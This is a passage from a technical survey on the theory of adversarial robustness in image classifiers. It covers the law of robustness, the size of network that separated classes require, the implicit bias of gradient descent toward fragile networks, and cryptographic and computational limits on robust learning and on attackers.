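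The law requires few parameters at the usual ℓ2 perturbation budget of 0.5. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image lies about 14 from the average image. A change of 0.5 is about 1/28 of that distance, so a network with outputs near 1 and −1 is robust if L is at most 28. Even with all 3,072 dimensions counted, the law then requires only about 200,000 parameters, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 networks have tens or hundreds of millions.

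### Whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry

The law also holds for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so gaps between classes are not an objection to it, but low dimension is. Bubeck and Sellke hope that an effective dimension can replace the number of pixels, and prove this for surfaces that curve strongly enough in every direction, as a sphere does. For MNIST, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

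In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust networks for ImageNet need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at a time when the largest robustly trained ones had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Dividing their estimate by their count of 14 million images gives an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. They also quote an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters. Networks of that size already existed. They warn that a narrow surface can behave as if it had more dimensions than it does, and they call the comparison highly speculative.

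The spread of the images limits the effective dimension, d/c in the formula. An image's position along the direction of greatest variance is a function with L = 1, so isoperimetry limits the variance in that direction to 4c/d. CIFAR-10 classes have a participation ratio of about 10, so at least a tenth of their variance lies in that direction. If the total variance is scaled to 1, d/c can't exceed 40. With 50,000 images, the law then requires at most 2 million parameters, even for L = 1.

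Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption. They proved that, for any distribution on a bounded space, a network with p parameters that fits n training points has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √(n/p). This bound doesn't depend on the dimension, so about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. They consider this closer to experience, since networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images robustly.

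Their second bound, that L is at least about n^(1/d), holds for networks of any size. They conclude that too much data can harm robustness, because fitting noisy labels on points that are closer together requires a function that changes faster. For CIFAR-10, though, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. Adding training images has improved robust accuracy on that dataset, which is consistent with the bound.

Three papers from 2026 extend the law of robustness to new cases. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* removes Bubeck and Sellke's restriction on the size of the weights for networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law fails without this restriction for networks with two hidden layers. *The Price of Robustness* derives a version for classifiers scored by their number of errors. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* needs only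 a weaker form of concentration, but it covers only distributions with a single peak, which excludes data that fall into separate groups.

### Separated classes that need enormous networks

Separated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists, but not that a network of practical size can represent it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, showed that if the classes are well separated, roughly N·d parameters are enough to robustly fit N training images of dimension d, or about 154 million parameters for the CIFAR-10 training set. Robustness on new inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d.

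Their example is a grid of points in the pixel cube. For a budget just below 8/255, each of the first 3,071 values takes one of 15 levels, which gives about 10^3,612 positions. Each position holds one point, whose last value is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below for the other. An ordinary classifier only has to check the last value. An attacker can erase that difference, so a robust classifier has to determine each point's class from the other 3,071 values. Since the classes are assigned arbitrarily, the network must be able to store a separate answer for almost every position. Their formula, leaving out constants, gives a minimum of about 10^615 parameters.

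The data in this example satisfy the separation condition but look nothing like photographs. They extend over the whole cube, and Li and colleagues require that no part of the grid has much less than its share of the probability. They compare this condition to the one in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, although their condition limits the density from below and Shafahi and colleagues' bound U_c limits it from above. The evidence that photographs are localised is evidence against either condition holding for them. The arbitrary labels are just as unrealistic, because no learner could infer them from examples. Even an unlimited network would fail on positions it had not seen.

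Li and colleagues also treat data on a k-dimensional surface. Some separated classes on such a surface require at least about

(2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters, again leaving out constants. For images of CIFAR-10's size at 8/255, this is only 12 parameters if k is 20, but about 160,000 if k is 40 and 10^23 if k is 100. The force of the bound thus depends on the intrinsic dimension, on which the estimates disagree. They prove, too, that a network exponential in k (with an extra factor of log d in the exponent) is always large enough. That guarantee covers only attackers who stay on the surface, whereas trained networks are weakest against changes that lead off it.

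### When gradient descent chooses a fragile network

Even if a robust network of moderate size exists, training may produce a non-robust one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved this for networks with one hidden layer and training points that are nearly perpendicular to each other. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training points to new inputs, for data that form k tight clusters. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and have length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes.

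A robust network for these data has one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit responds only to inputs near its cluster, so just one is active around any input, and an attacker needs a change of order √d to fool the network. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps finds a network that a change of order √(d/k) can fool, provided that both classes contain a fair share of the clusters. The same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on nearly all inputs. Using a wider network or a different starting point doesn't prevent this.

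Training favours small weights, which can make a network vulnerable to small changes in its input. Earlier theorems show that if training continues long enough, the weights approach a solution to the first-order conditions for fitting every example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Sharing units among several clusters takes less total weight than giving each cluster its own unit. With 100 perpendicular clusters split evenly between two classes, two shared units need about a seventh of the weight that 100 separate units do. But a shared unit responds to movement in all its clusters' directions at once, so an attacker can change its output by combining small movements in each direction.

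The objections to the concentration argument do not apply to these results, because both papers already assume localised, well-separated data. Photographs violate a different assumption, that the points or clusters are nearly perpendicular. If a CIFAR-10 class has a participation ratio of 10, the cosine of the angle between two of its images, measured from the class average, is typically about 0.3. In 3,072 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues' theorem would then cover a training set of only one image. In their experiments, however, the same perturbation still worked on datasets much larger than the theorem allows.

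The theorems of Frei and colleagues also require extremely tight clusters. For ten exactly perpendicular clusters in 3,072 dimensions, their condition allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.017 per value, when the values have a typical size of 1, so each cluster would consist of near-copies of a single picture. The theorems also apply to networks trained almost to completion by ordinary training, while the most robust networks come from adversarial training.

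*Feature Averaging* (2024) similarly proves that gradient descent learns averages of the clusters and produces a network about √k times less robust than the best one. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a broader explanation, that networks fit simple features first and neglect robust ones that are harder to learn.

### Changing the network or the labels

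If the fault lies in what training prefers, a different design might correct it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed how hidden units respond. An ordinary unit (a ReLU) outputs the product w·x of its weights and the input when this is positive, and zero otherwise. Theirs outputs

(w·x)^p / |w|^(p−1)

when w·x is positive. For p above 1, this sharply reduces the response to inputs at a wide angle to w. During training, each unit is then drawn towards the cluster closest to its own direction instead of the average of its class.

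In a calculation for data with K perpendicular cluster centres of length 1 and little noise, a classifier built from the two class averages fails when an attacker moves an input by about 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier built from the separate clusters fails only at about 0.71, whatever K is. No classifier could do better, because 0.71 is half the distance between any two centres.

Min and Vidal conjectured that training finds the better classifier, but they gave only a partial proof, which covers the early phase of training on simplified data. Their experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agree with the conjecture. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later proof that gradient descent with very small steps can learn robust classifiers for clusters of this kind.

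Another remedy is to give the network finer labels. Xiong and colleagues report that splitting a class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness. This fits the theory, since a unit that responds equally to cats and dogs can't be used to distinguish them.

Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, a task in which each digit is a natural cluster. Larger values of p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But the hidden units had not learned the individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem does not fully explain the improvement.

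## Limits from computation

A robust classifier of photographs may exist, and the available images may contain enough information to identify it, but finding it could take an infeasible amount of computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proposed this as a reason why every known classifier has adversarial examples. They also considered three other explanations: that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too many training examples, and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They constructed an artificial task in which computation is the only obstacle.

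### Few examples but too many queries

A learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. It tests every candidate classifier against attacks on the training examples and keeps the one that does best. A bad candidate is unlikely to do well on a large training set, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Bubeck and colleagues extend this to classes that an image generator can closely imitate. The number of examples needed is then at most proportional to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, apart from a logarithmic factor. They take this as evidence that a shortage of data is not the problem, but the evidence is thin for photographs. For a generator with 10 million weights and 10 layers, the bound is 100 million examples before constants, which is 2,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's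 training set. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) gives a more general result. If a learner must handle every possible distribution, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is compatible with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where robustness requires extra examples because ordinary learning is unusually easy.

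Nobody knows how to prove that every fast algorithm fails at a learning task of this kind, so Bubeck and colleagues considered a restricted type, the statistical-query algorithm. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of at most τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description, since each step uses an average over examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T queries.

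Their task hides the difference between the classes in a few directions. In a simplified one-dimensional version, class A takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and class B takes −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no skew, like the standard bell curve, yet no value of A lies within 0.73 of a value of B. The d-dimensional version uses k perpendicular directions chosen at random. An input's coordinate along each of them is drawn from A or B according to its class, and all the other directions contain noise from the standard bell curve. The classes are at least 0.73√k apart, or 2.3 for k = 10, so anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly. The averages and variances don't reveal those directions, because they are the same for both classes in every direction.

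The actual construction matches many more properties of the bell curve and blurs the values slightly. A query can then reveal the difference only if it happens to align with the hidden directions, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular sets of directions to try. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise, whereas a learner with unlimited time needs only about d examples.

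In the construction so far, even ordinary classification is hard. Adding one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other makes it easy. A linear classifier using this coordinate makes no mistakes, but an attacker with a perturbation budget above ρ can erase the difference, leaving only the hidden directions to distinguish the classes.

The robust classifier in this task tolerates changes of up to about √(log d), while a typical input has length √d. For d = 3,072, these are about 2.8 and 55, ignoring constants. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues believe that these methods also fail, but could not prove it.

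### A robust feature behind a secret key

Cryptographic constructions remove the restriction to statistical queries, but they rely on an unproved assumption that most cryptographers accept. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a simple construction that uses a pseudorandom function F, which turns a string of bits x into a single bit using a secret key. F(x) is quick to compute with the key, but without it no fast algorithm can predict F(x) for a new x better than a coin toss, even after seeing the answers for many other strings.

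Each input consists of its label, followed by x and a check bit that equals F(x) in class 0 and the opposite in class 1. The construction repeats each bit of x and the check bit three times to protect them against tampering. This repetition comes from a similar proof in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019); Degwekar and colleagues use a more efficient code. Suppose x is 101 and F(101) is 1.

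| Input | Label bit | x, each bit tripled | Check bit, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 | 111 000 111 | 111 |
| Class 1 | 1 | 111 000 111 | 000 |
| Class 1 after the attack | 0 | 111 000 111 | 000 |

An ordinary learner soon discovers that the first bit always gives the class. An attacker who may flip one bit can flip that one and make the classifier fail. Someone with the key ignores the first bit and takes a majority vote in each group of three, which gives x = 101 and a check bit of 0. Since F(101) is 1, which differs from the check bit, the input belongs to class 1. One flip can't change any majority, so this classifier is robust to any single flip. The robust feature is the relation between x and the check bit, which looks random to anyone without the key.

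In a full-sized version, x is long and the key might have 128 bits, which allows about 3 × 10^38 keys. Each training example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 150 examples almost certainly single out the right one. But a computer that tested 10^18 keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all, and a much faster method would break F. With the more efficient code, the robust classifier withstands flips to an eighth of the encoded bits, but no fast learner can beat chance, even against an attacker who only sets the first bit to 0.

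If F is replaced with a function that no fast algorithm can compute, a robust classifier still exists, but it is infeasible to use, let alone find. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already pointed out this possibility in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. They also gave the first cryptographic task in which a fast robust classifier was supposed to exist but be infeasible to learn. One class consists of random bits, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the prime factors of a certain large number.

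Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in that argument. The known test for the generator's output works only on intact strings, so after an attack the classifier has to try every set of bits the attacker might have flipped. In a 1,000-bit string, there are about 170 million ways to flip three bits but about 10^41 ways to flip twenty. The fast classifier is therefore known to withstand only a small, fixed number of flips. Using an error-correcting code fixes the construction.

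Robust learning can be infeasible even for a learner that fully knows the data distribution. In another of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks, the strings in class 0 are sums of strings from a fixed list (adding bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0), and class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can quickly work out how to generate new examples of both classes. But once an attacker flips some bits at random, telling the classes apart amounts to learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Better image generators have helped train robust networks, but this example suggests that even a perfect generator would not guarantee a robust classifier.

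### Simple kinds of classifier

The cryptographic tasks involve functions designed to resist learning, but simpler rules can pose the same problem. Gourdeau and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the rule depends on 40 bits of a 1,000-bit input. A random input satisfies it about once in a trillion times, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no" and reveal almost nothing about which bits matter. Yet more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1, and an attacker who can flip 20 bits can change the correct answer for these inputs to "yes". The learner can't tell which flips do this, so for some choice of the 40 bits it must often be wrong.

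This limit comes from a lack of information, so more computing power would not help. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip, even for linear classifiers. Both results use the error-region definition, and the attack works by changing the correct answer, whereas the inevitability argument for images assumes the perturbation is too small to do that. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the output with the original label, a classifier that always answers "no" would be almost perfect here.

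*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) identifies a limit that comes from computation. It studies classifiers that compute a polynomial of the input values and answer according to its sign. For a linear polynomial, the effect of the worst ℓ∞ attack is easy to calculate, so a learner can allow for it. If a perfectly robust linear classifier exists, a fast algorithm finds one that is nearly as good. A quadratic polynomial also contains products of pairs of values, and finding the worst attack on it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

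Their algorithm for quadratic classifiers therefore loses some robustness. If some quadratic classifier withstands every change of up to ε, the algorithm finds one that withstands changes of up to about ε/√(log n). For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving out constants, an ε of 8/255 would shrink to about 3/255. Under a standard conjecture, fast algorithms can't avoid some loss. A fast algorithm required to withstand changes of up to the full ε can't guarantee a failure rate below one quarter, although learning quadratic classifiers without the robustness requirement is easy.

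The result applies only to learners that must produce a quadratic classifier, though this is a natural type. To show that the loss is unavoidable, the proof places about n² points so that they almost determine the polynomial's coefficients. In the case that matters, a robust classifier exists, so points from different classes are more than 2ε apart. A nearest-neighbour rule that memorised the points would therefore be robust and quick to learn.

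### Whether photographs are hard in this way

One objection is that these distributions were constructed only for the proofs. Photographs have no label pixel, and nobody has found anything in them like a relation that needs a secret key. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call a hardness result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and add that there is no agreed description of the distribution of images.

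The constructions still show that even when a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, there may be no practical training method that finds it. Wide separation between image classes, for instance, doesn't by itself show that robust training is feasible, because the classes in the secret-key task are widely separated too.

Measured accuracies show that photographs are not as hard to classify under attack as the cryptographic tasks, where no fast learner does better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10% accuracy, while trained networks reach about 75% under attack at the usual perturbation budget. Some of the remaining errors could still come from features that are infeasible to learn, but none of these theorems predicts such a partial effect.

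Degwekar and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that photographs are hard in this way, which is that such hardness could be used to build cryptography. Suppose a robust classifier exists, but one fixed, fast attack defeats every classifier that a fast learner can find. If the attack is applied to inputs from both classes, the robust classifier can tell the two attacked groups apart, but no fast learner can. Such a pair of distributions is enough to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and a one-way function is enough to build secret-key encryption.

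If a learner can also generate fresh examples, the task comes close to public-key encryption. To send a 0 or a 1, the sender would pick a picture of a cat or a dog and perturb it adversarially, and the recipient would decode the result with the robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification yielded such a scheme, and they suggest that an undiscovered algorithm could feasibly learn robust classifiers for natural tasks.

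This is an argument from plausibility. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the conclusion would be strange only because the functions came from photographs. The theorem also requires a single attack that works against every learner, whereas the strongest attacks on image networks use the gradients of the network they target. Degwekar and colleagues don't know how to derive one-way functions from the weaker assumption that each classifier has its own fast attack. Photographs could therefore be hard to classify robustly in that weaker sense without providing a way to build a cipher.

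### Attackers with limited computing power

The concentration theorems prove that most inputs have an error nearby, but a classifier might still be protected if finding that error takes too much computation. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that computational limits give no such protection when the input values are independent and distance is the number of values changed. If the error rate stays above some constant, a fast attack finds an error for almost every input by changing about √n of its n values. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extended this result to much smaller error rates, such as 1/n.

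Their attack goes through the values in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the input will end up in the error set if all later values are random. It picks the most favourable value if that would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, or if the existing value would divide it by at least that factor. Otherwise it changes nothing. With exact estimates, the input always ends up as an error, and for an error rate α the average number of changes is at most

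ln(1/α)/λ + nλ/2.

With the best choice of λ, the number of changes is √(2n·ln(1/α)), or about 300 for 10,000 values and an error rate of 1%. For random bits, the existence theorem guarantees an error within 234 flips for 99% of inputs, so the fast attack needs only slightly more changes than an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker must be able to check whether any chosen input is an error. Trying random changes close to the original would take exponentially many attempts.

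Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images. Pixel values depend on one another, and their extension to dependent values doesn't solve this problem. In that extension, changing one value affects how all the later ones are drawn, so an attacker who altered one pixel might end up with a very different picture.

In practice, attackers of image networks follow gradients and don't need concentration, but more computation can still help them. Awasthi and colleagues designed an attack for networks with one hidden layer that found more adversarial examples on MNIST than the standard gradient attack. It was slower, taking about 200 seconds for each optimisation problem on a desktop computer.

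For some artificial tasks, limits on the attacker's computing power protect the classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attach a short digital signature to each input, along with the key for checking it. The key is stored in an error-correcting code, which stops the attacker from substituting another key. The new classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it is invalid. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible. With unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature, and the total change would remain small because signatures are short. Many adversarial examples therefore exist, but no fast attacker can find them.

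Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier must always answer. Fast attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time. They proved that any such gap can exist only if some problems are hard to solve in typical cases, not just in the worst case.

They anticipate the objection that their tasks are ad hoc. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier at all, and that there are exponentially many ways to alter a high-dimensional input, which leaves room for a similar gap in natural tasks. They suggest proving robustness only against fast attackers, since existing guarantees also cover attackers with unlimited computing power and may understate how well a network resists real ones. It is still an open question whether this could work for images.
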